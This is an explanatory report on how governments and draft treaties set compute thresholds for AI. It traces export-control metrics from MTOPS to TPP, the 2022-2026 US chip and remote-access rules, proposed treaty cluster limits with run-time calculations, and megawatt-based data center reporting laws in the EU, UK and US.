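CTP counted operations on short numbers, and by the early 2000s cheap processors could do many of these for video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that counting them overstated the processors' capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also tended to underrate vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and which the bureau considered more important for national security.

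The calculation had become difficult. It sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and experts could disagree on the answer even with those details.

Clusters were a more basic problem because the rules applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import many computers below the limit and connect them. GAO therefore called the system ineffective in December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS and known clusters reached 70,000. A computing center in India that was on the US list of buyers that might divert technology to weapons programs was already advertising a design based on clusters of workstations. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

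Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to operate. Without a manufacturer's software, the cluster's owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A homemade cluster of 70,000 MTOPS was therefore less useful than a commercial supercomputer with the same rating, but it still undermined a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

Officials considered counting processors instead, or adding the speed of memory and of the connections between machines to the measure. They rejected these options because of problems with definitions or because manufacturers would have had to disclose even more confidential data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single parameter could adequately measure a computer system. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better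 than none.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which it measures in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The formula adds up the processors in a machine:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate for additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because non-vector processors usually achieved a much smaller share of their peak rate than vector processors did. The first limit, 0.75 WT, therefore allowed 2.5 trillion FLOP/s from non-vector processors but 0.83 trillion from vector processors.

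APP was easier to calculate because the necessary figures were usually in public product literature. It excluded the combined performance of most clusters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters add processors together only if a manufacturer's proprietary high-speed network connects them. If the network is an industry standard, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, they count only the fastest single server.

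In the guide's examples, one AMD processor running at 2.6 gigahertz has an APP of 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors has an APP of 6.4 WT, more than eight times the limit. If a buyer instead puts 4,096 processors of the same speed into four-processor servers and connects the servers by Ethernet, the APP is 0.006 WT, less than a hundredth of the limit.

The bureau did this because Chinese clusters made from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and it wanted to concentrate on machines it could still control. But APP would be almost useless today as a measure of a facility's size. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, so each cluster would count as only one server. The formula also gives a rate of zero to any chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, including chips designed only for the shorter numbers used in AI, however fast they are.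 The 2023 reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second avoided both problems by counting connected machines together and not requiring 64-bit operations.

### A supercomputer defined by speed and volume

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued new controls on chips and supercomputers for China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). That volume equals that of 400 cabinets, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. A seller that knew its chips or other listed goods were going into such a system in China needed a license.

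This is closer to a facility threshold than the MTOPS limits were, because it applies to a whole system's combined capacity. It also specifies the number formats. By NVIDIA's ratings for the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, about 3,000 H100s reach either limit. Reaching the 2023 order's threshold would take 34 times as many H100s, counting 16-bit operations.

The volume condition has some appeal because an inspector can measure a room more easily than the speed of its network. However, the result then depends on how tightly the owner packs the equipment. A system with 100 petaFLOP/s spread evenly through 83,200 cubic feet has only 50 petaFLOP/s in any space of the specified size, 41,600 cubic feet.

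Better chips make this kind of avoidance harder. With eight H100s in a server and four servers in a cabinet, 3,000 H100s fill about 94 cabinets, less than a quarter of the permitted space. To stay below the limit, an owner would have to spread them over more than four times the space they need. Faster chips would fill fewer cabinets, so the multiple would be larger. The volume condition therefore excludes fewer systems as hardware improves, even without amendment.

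### How chip makers responded to the chip limits

The October 2022 rule also set a limit for individual chips. It covered chips that had a Total Processing Performance (TPP, a name adopted later) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The rule included the data-transfer condition because chips that exchange data quickly are more useful in large clusters.

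NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. Its TPP was 4,992, and its connections ran at 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed connections. Both could be sold without a license because their connections were too slow to meet the second condition.

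In October 2023 the bureau removed the bandwidth condition. It kept the 4,800 limit, renaming the measure TPP, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the strictest category then covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

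The density test addresses a smaller version of the cluster problem. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and the buyer could reconnect them. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density limit if its area is 270 square millimeters or less.

NVIDIA adapted again with the H20, whose TPP of roughly 2,370 is just below the 2,400 at which a further category in the 2023 rule began. Neither the TPP test nor the density test covered the chip's fast memory, though by January 2026 the bureau was also considering memory bandwidth.

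The limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP) stayed the same for more than two years. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) still lists it for the strictest category. When the limit began, NVIDIA's A100 exceeded it by only 4 percent. NVIDIA's B200, from 2024, has a TPP of 36,000, seven and a half times the limit.

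Officials in the 1990s would probably have called a fixed limit obsolete, since they raised theirs when faster machines became common. The newer rules are meant to keep Chinese companies behind the best available hardware, and a fixed limit does this better as chips improve. Whether a threshold has aged badly therefore depends on whether it is meant to follow the market or keep some buyers behind it. The government did eventually relax the newer rules. In January 2026 it eased license review for chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

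### Caps for countries and large installations

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited total computing capacity as well as individual chips. Eighteen close allies faced few restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo could not receive the chips. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for ordinary buyers through 2027.

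Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the main allowances in numbers of chips. A country could double its cap to 100,000 through an agreement with the US government. A company that met strict security requirements could get up to 320,000 H100s, and an order of up to 1,700 needed no license and did not count toward the cap.

A cap on total processing performance (TPP) allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. The 790 million TPP cap would have covered about 22,000 B200s. A cap of 50,000 chips would have allowed more than twice as much computing capacity if the buyer chose B200s.

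Nobody knows how well these caps would have worked. Compliance with most of the rule was due by May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the regulations on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that they had "never been enforced".

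In March 2026 the Commerce Department was considering tiers based on the number of chips instead. Shipments of up to 1,000 NVIDIA GB300s would have received a simplified review. Buyers would have needed approval for larger installations before applying for a license. At 200,000 chips run by one company in one country, the buyer would also have had to invest in US data centers, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

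This draft measured capacity in units of a particular chip, as other proposals do with the H100. At 16-bit precision, 200,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or five times the capacity in the 2023 reporting order. The details were unsettled, and coverage differed on inspections. Tom's Hardware's first account says they could begin with the middle tier, while its *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* mentions them only for the largest. The rule the department issued in November used a different kind of threshold.

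### From selling machines to running them

An export limit usually applies once, when the seller ships the machine, and officials found it hard to track what happened to machines afterward. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 end-use inspections were overdue, including some for computers no longer fast enough to need controls. China had also refused access to some advanced machines. In the 1990s Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons site despite US licensing rules, and moved them to a commercial center only after two years of negotiations.

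The history of MTOPS export limits provides little evidence about how a threshold would work for data centers in operation. When the government raised an export limit, sellers could ship faster machines the next day, and existing owners usually did not have to do anything. A facility threshold applies continuously to a building whose owner may add chips every month. Lowering it could force the owner to stop using equipment that was legal when installed.

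Renting computing power exposed this gap. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced AI chips, but for several years they apparently could rent them in data centers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for these rentals to rising chip imports in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP on such rentals. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides capacity above this limit to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that capacity in several data centers counts together if they share resources and work as one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that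 choose products for online shoppers.

The limit equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. It would equal between 60 and 86 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, depending on which 4-bit rating one uses, or roughly one 72-chip cabinet. It applies to the capacity available to the restricted customers, so a data center with 100,000 H100s is not covered if all its customers are American.

Unlike most earlier export limits, this one can apply long after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can require new authorization if the operator starts using them for restricted customers. The government's legal authority for this could be challenged. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover computing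 capacity provided as a service, and had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access.

Data centers that already provided more than 12 million TPP to such customers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19, 2026) to continue. There is therefore no record yet of how operators calculate their customers' share or how the bureau checks it.

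## Which treaty proposals limit cluster capacity, and where do they draw the line?

Some draft treaties would limit how much computing capacity anyone may operate, including the owners of existing data centers, whereas export rules restrict who may buy or rent fast machines. Researchers and advocates wrote the drafts, and no government has adopted one.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal with verification and leave the thresholds open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP but set no limit on the rate of computation. The other three limit both the total and the rate: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023; current version March 2025), an essay by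 the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre argues against building AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level.

The table shows the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, with the rates converted into H100s at 16 bits.

| Proposal | Total FLOP: ban | Total FLOP: oversight | Rate: ban | Rate: oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |
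| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |

Scher and colleagues set the lowest size threshold for supervision, but they would not ban any facility for being large. A company could keep 100,000 H100s as long as it declared them and inspectors could check their use. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, which is stricter than the word "monitoring" in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison suggests.

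A ban at 10^19 FLOP/s would have covered all 39 sites with working AI chips that Epoch AI listed in June 2026, and a ban at 10^20 would have covered 25. These counts use each site's 16-bit capacity and treat each site as a single cluster.

### From a rate limit to a minimum run time

A rate limit determines how quickly someone could complete an illegally large run on a cluster of the permitted size:

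shortest run time = permitted total FLOP ÷ (utilization × rate)

*A Narrow Path* proposes a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s per cluster. At full utilization (100% of the cluster's peak rate), a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years, on a cluster at that limit. The same run takes 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s.

| Size of run | Cluster | At 100% utilization | At 50% utilization |
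|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days | 231 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 16 H100s | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 15 days |

A long run time gives an authority a chance to notice a violation and stop it before the model is finished. An inspector who visits once a year could miss a 116-day run entirely, but would have at least three chances to catch a 3.2-year run.

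Aguirre's two pairs of numbers have the same ratio, and so do those of Miotti and colleagues. A run of 10^25 FLOP, where Miotti and colleagues would begin oversight of training, takes 116 days at 10^18 FLOP/s and 3.2 years at 10^17 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues instead want their cluster limit to protect the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could pass their lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, which they accept because they consider models of that size harmless with current methods.

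The formula can also give a rate limit for a proposal that has none. If Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted a run of 10^25 FLOP to take four years at 50 percent utilization, they would have to limit unsupervised clusters to 160 H100s.

All these times assume 16-bit arithmetic and a single cluster, although an operator might divide a run among several. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which is twice as fast on an H100, so their two estimates at 50 percent utilization are 2 years and 7.3 days. Newer chips could shorten the times further. Six of NVIDIA's B200s count as 13.7 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, which is below the limit. If a developer could train a useful model on them with 4-bit numbers, the six chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 months.

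### What Aguirre's limit applies to

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which one AI system may perform inference, counting its connected neural networks and other software together. A company could still own a cluster above that limit and run several separate systems on it, although the comparison table gives the impression that Aguirre would ban such clusters.

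*Keep the Future Human*'s Appendixes define this rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one network running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the limit works like a capacity threshold when a single system fills the whole cluster. It doesn't work that way when a cluster is split between unconnected systems. For example, 500,000 H100s have a combined speed of 4.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but if they run ten unconnected systems of equal size, each system stays below the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

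The limit is harder to apply to a popular chatbot, because many copies of one model answer different users at the same time. A large service could exceed the limit if all the copies count as one system, but hardly any service would come close if each conversation counts as its own series of outputs.

The rate limit does not restrict training, so a developer could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 12 days on a cluster of 10^21 FLOP/s, rather than the 116 days it would take at the maximum rate. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the computation that led to an output, including training and any earlier AI outputs on which it depends, but the count goes back only to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. On a literal reading, a system operating at the maximum rate without human input would use up its allowance within 116 days.

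Keep the Future Human proposes a capacity threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s. Chips in a fast-connected cluster of that capacity would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue operating, and the governor would receive data on their use. Developers would also have to report the total computation used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, under such a system. He leaves the counting rules to a standards organization, and the choice of number format could make this happen sooner. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,010 H100s at 16 bits, but only 29 of NVIDIA's Rubins at the 4-bit training rate. Miotti and colleagues would require a license at 10^17 FLOP/s, which three Rubins would reach if that limit includes 4-bit operations.

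### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues define their unit, the "covered chip cluster", in much more detail, as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 for each H100. Sixteen H100s are exactly at both limits, so their owner could keep them unmonitored, but adding a seventeenth would make them a covered cluster.

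The memory limit, which the table by Koopmanschap and Barten omits, matters for chips with low computing capacity and a lot of memory. An NVIDIA H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so the capacity limit alone would allow 106 of them. But each has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues added this limit to prevent developers from spreading an illegal training run over many small sets of chips. Training often takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), so a set of chips at the limit can hold a model of about 80 billion parameters during training.

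Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers have a combined bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second.
- A network links them to work on a job together.

The 25-gigabit threshold applies to the combined speed of all connections, whereas the 2023 US order used the speed of each link. Three 10-gigabit cables between two groups of servers would therefore be enough to make them one cluster. The last condition has no minimum speed, so machines in different cities that train one model over the public internet also form a single cluster, although inspectors may find such a cluster hard to detect.

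The location condition is very broad. The draft's examples include three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, and the definition does not require them to share a network or an owner. Under a literal reading, three university departments that each keep one such server in the same building could have a covered cluster without knowing it. A final text would need to define how close together the chips must be and whether ownership matters. Other examples are clearer, such as a single cabinet with 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

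### Moving chips into monitored facilities

A country that joined the treaty would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's administrative agency. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. The country would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance, and the agency would have to approve it. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

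Scher and colleagues think that large data centers could mostly stay where they are, because owners could convert sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by adding monitoring equipment and physical security. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers use rented ones. In the United States, the government might use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires it to pay compensation.

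Inspectors would be present in declared facilities at first, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the agency could not verify. The agency could limit the speed of the chips or the connections between them, so that the chips could serve users but not train large models. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. These powers partly make up for the treaty's lack of an upper limit on facility size.

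The duty also covers military and intelligence data centers, because the definition depends only on the hardware. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to these sites, with more automated monitoring in its place. Scher and colleagues admit that such exceptions could make the treaty seem unfair. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters during that time.

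Koopmanschap and Barten found that only one of the eight proposals, by Scher and colleagues, requires chips to be consolidated. Aguirre would leave the chips in place because he thinks they already have the security features needed for a first version of remote control. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass such controls today, and think robust ones would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. Moving thousands of small clusters would be a needless expense if Aguirre is right about the chips. Otherwise, his permission system would not stop the owners who most want to evade it.

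Scher and colleagues also consider introducing the duty in stages. Countries could declare and centralize data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but governments could use that time to hide smaller clusters. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing similarly started with what inspectors could find, leaving out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

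### Who may change the numbers

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect them to change. The agency's director-general can propose a new cluster limit, and any member of the Executive Council can veto it. The council initially has only two members, the United States and China. The director-general can change the limit immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

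This is much faster than the American procedure for computer exports in the 1990s, but it is more fragile, because an emergency change lapses if the United States and China disagree about it. Better training methods let the same chips produce more capable models, so a deadlock over lowering the limit would favor the side that wants looser rules.

The agency could test models trained under the treaty to judge whether the limits are still low enough. Scher and colleagues think it might have to lower the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents. Anyone with 9 to 16 H100s would then have to move machines they could legally keep at home or in an office before.

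Aguirre would let an international agency lower his limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that proved safe.

### Is 16 chips too few?

The limit of 16 H100s looks very low next to current practice. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would need 2,000 years for one of them. Models trained on that scale have not caused a catastrophe, so a critic may see no reason to restrict much smaller clusters. If a treaty only had to make training such a model take 50 years, the limit could be 64 H100s, even if better algorithms cut the necessary computation tenfold.

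Scher and colleagues would ban much smaller training runs, starting at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They chose this level because nobody can predict how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. A cluster of 64 H100s is too large by this standard, because at 50 percent utilization it would complete a run of that size in a year at 16 bits, or in six months at 8 bits.

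Arms control treaties have set limits below existing practice before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But those governments knew what a battleship could do, whereas the case for a limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on uncertainty about future models.

Improvements in algorithms are another reason for the low limit. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends, the critic's factor of ten would last about two years. In less than six years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025, and the treaty might have to last for decades. The treaty would also ban research on better training methods, so the right number of chips depends on how well that ban works. Someone who considers today's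 models safe could defend a limit of 64 H100s if the ban were effective, but even 16 would eventually be too many without an effective ban.

The limit should also affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that very few individuals own that many. Better chips would weaken this argument. A single Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 at its 4-bit training rate, or nearly nine H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep one unmonitored but not two. The treaty would slow this trend by banning research on faster and more efficient AI chips.

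Enforcement is the main obstacle to a lower limit. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding them may become quite difficult below 100. They expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce and chose it partly because a lower one would be harder.

The 16-chip limit does little to enforce the treaty's ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues justify the limit by how long a run of 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP would take. The post-training ban is meant for powerful models from before the treaty, many of which anyone can already download. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break it in 146 days at 16 bits or 73 days at 8 bits, assuming 50 percent utilization. To stretch this to two years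 at 8 bits, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored owners to 1.6 H100s. Since that is hardly practical, enforcement would depend on the draft's other tools, such as protection for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

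## Which laws and proposals register data centers by megawatts?

No government has adopted the chip limits in the draft treaties, but several already regulate data centers by their electrical power, mainly for energy policy. Officials want to know how much electricity and water the buildings use, whether the grid can supply them, and who should pay for new power lines. As a result, operators must disclose a great deal about cooling and backup generators and almost nothing about chips.

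### The European Union's register

The EU has a detailed register in force. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on their data centers, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The threshold is 500 kilowatts of "installed information technology power demand", the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. This measure excludes cooling and does not depend on how heavily the equipment is used.

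An operator that cannot determine this figure may report the maximum IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support, as long as it states which figure it used. A new hall designed for 1 megawatt but holding only 300 kilowatts of equipment is below the threshold on the first measure and above it on the second.

Five hundred kilowatts can power roughly 385 to 500 H100s and their servers. The reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, with computing capacity measured at 16-bit precision, corresponds to 100 to 130 megawatts, or 200 to 260 times as much power.

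Operators must report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year. They give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area and installed IT power. They also report its total energy consumption, how much energy the IT equipment used and how much came from backup generators. The report also covers water, waste heat and renewable energy.

The form does not distinguish AI from other computing. It lists three types of data center: "enterprise" (a company runs the site for its own needs), "colocation" (customers install their own machines) and "co-hosting" (customers use machines that the operator provides). A company that trains AI models in its own data center would tick "enterprise", and so would a bank that runs its own data center to keep its accounts.

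The reports go into a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. The Commission can see every entry and each member state can see those from its own territory, but the public can see only totals for each country and for the whole EU. The Commission collects the data to rate sustainability, but it also enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, so it already holds information it might want for AI oversight.

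The public totals are too coarse to show much about frontier facilities. According to Lev, Hodges and Neal, energy lawyers at HWG, the size classes run from "very small", at 100 to 500 kilowatts of installed power, to "very large", at over 10 megawatts. The smallest class is below the reporting threshold. The largest starts at about the power of 7,700 to 10,000 H100s and has no upper limit, so a 12-megawatt site and a gigawatt campus fall into the same class.

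Each data center on a shared campus files its own report, although a single data center may consist of several buildings. Only officials can add up the entries for a campus, because they know the owners and locations.

### How many European operators report?

About 770 facilities reported in the first round, covering 2023. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* says these were 36 percent of eligible sites, which implies that about 2,140 sites were eligible and some 1,370 did not report. The figures come from EY's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a technical report for the Commission.

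The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round, in 2025, and that the data for 2024 again raised doubts about quality. The Uptime Institute has a stake in the matter because it advises and certifies data center operators, but its criticism fits the low response in the first round.

The missing sites could be mostly small, so counting them does not measure how much computing capacity is missing. Industry figures are not reliable totals to compare with the register either, because they cover different areas and may measure different things. The European Data Centre Association counted 14,784 megawatts of IT capacity in Europe in 2025, up from 10,539 in 2023, according to Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. Jones Day's *EU Data Center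 Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* (2026) gives roughly 10 gigawatts for the EU, rising to about 35 by 2030.

The European Commission is adding to the scheme. On July 2, 2026, it published a revised draft of a mandatory sustainability rating and electronic label for data centers, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. It also plans to work on minimum performance standards. Both would give operators a stronger reason to report accurately, but only for energy data.

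### Security rules in Britain

The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would treat large data centers as essential services. It would cover data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Their operators would have to identify themselves to a regulator, manage risks to their systems and report serious cyber incidents.

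The higher threshold for in-house sites makes sense if the aim is to protect services that other businesses depend on, but it would suit AI oversight less well. The rules would cover a company renting space to ordinary businesses in a 1-megawatt data center, but not an AI developer with 7,000 H100s in its own building, which would have an IT load of 7 to 9 megawatts. The bill does not distinguish between AI and other computing.

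### The 100-megawatt definition in US permitting

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.

The order is meant to speed up construction. Qualifying projects can get loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and access to federal land. No one has to register, though a federal council may list projects on its public Permitting Dashboard with their review schedules.

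At a PUE of 1.25, a facility load of 100 megawatts leaves 80 megawatts for the computers, enough for about 62,000 to 80,000 H100s. Their combined computing capacity is above the 2023 order's threshold if measured in 8-bit operations, but below it if measured in 16-bit operations. The 2025 order counts only new load, so a 300-megawatt AI site that grows by 90 megawatts does not qualify as a project, while a new 110-megawatt site does.

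The words "dedicated to AI" are easy to apply in the order because the developer benefits from being above the threshold and will want to prove it. If a law used the same words to impose duties, developers would be tempted to describe part of their load as ordinary cloud computing. At a site with 150 megawatts of new load, half of it for AI, only 75 megawatts count toward the threshold. The order contains no method for dividing the load of a building whose machines do both AI and other work.

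### Large-load rules in the states

US states mostly regulate data centers as large customers of electric utilities. Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) covers new or expanded connections of 75 megawatts or more at one site. Utilities learn about projects early through connection requests, but many of these requests are for projects that no one will build. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, which inflates demand forecasts, so the law requires customers to tell the utility whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

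A 2026 Florida law requires utilities to set minimum service terms for "large load customers" and restricts water permits for large data centers, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). A Virginia bill would create separate charges from January 2027 for customers that need at least 25 megawatts or have an annual load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75 percent. A high load factor means that the customer uses power steadily. The charges could also reach manufacturers, according to Mondaq's *Data Centers Virginia Bill SB 253 Directed at Large Electricity Users*.

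On July 1, 2026, Virginia separately began taxing the electricity that data centers consume, under the Virginia General Assembly's budget item *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Such a tax produces regular records of consumption, which may be more accurate than a survey because they determine how much tax is owed.

New York legislators have proposed lower thresholds. *US state drafts plan for data center regulations* (Dietrich, 2025) examined a bill from December 2024 that has since died. Anyone planning a data center that could consume 5 megawatts "at any moment" would have had to hold at least two public hearings and give the state's Public Service Commission detailed projections before construction. Operators of running data centers would also have had to file annual reports, and the definitions were so broad that a single server rack might have qualified as a data center.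 Only five of the bill's 29 reporting items matched the EU's, so a company with sites in both places would have had to collect two largely different sets of data.

A later New York bill would pause new data centers above 20 megawatts for three years, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*, an unsigned account. The account also reports that at least 12 states had moratorium bills by early 2026.

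### Disclosure bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner introduced S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on July 21. The bill would require operators to disclose information about any data center with a "power demand" of 25 megawatts or more, regardless of what it computes. They would report to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, or to their state if it chose to collect the reports. The two federal agencies would publish the reports on individual sites every year, whereas the EU publishes totals.

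An operator would first submit estimates 180 days before opening. It would then report each year on its peak demand in megawatts, monthly electricity use, power usage effectiveness, long-term power contracts and any on-site generation. It would also list its backup equipment and the hours it ran. An operator that knowingly skipped a report or filed a misleading one could be penalized $100,000 a day. Nondisclosure agreements could not block the required disclosures, and officials could check an operator's figures against information from electric utilities.

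The text does not define "power demand", which could mean peak draw or design capacity. It also requires operators to report the electricity "contracted for or consumed" each month, without specifying which.

Only the tax part of S.5054 separates AI from other computing. It would deny a fast tax write-off to an "AI data center" unless the building has a high environmental certification. The bill defines an AI data center as a site with at least one graphics chip and at least 20 percent of its use devoted to AI. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill gives no method for calculating the 20 percent. The share could be measured by floor area, electricity, machine-hours or revenue. Because AI racks draw so much power, a site that gives 10 percent of its floor to AI could easily use 40 percent of its power there. King & Spalding thought the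 bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

Senator Richard Durbin's bill, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, also sets its threshold at 25 megawatts, but measures it as peak demand at each site. According to PolicyRisk's summary, operators would report annually to the states, including projections for the next five years, and the states would pass only anonymized totals to federal agencies. The projections might be the most useful part for AI oversight, but federal agencies couldn't tell from the totals which operators they came from.

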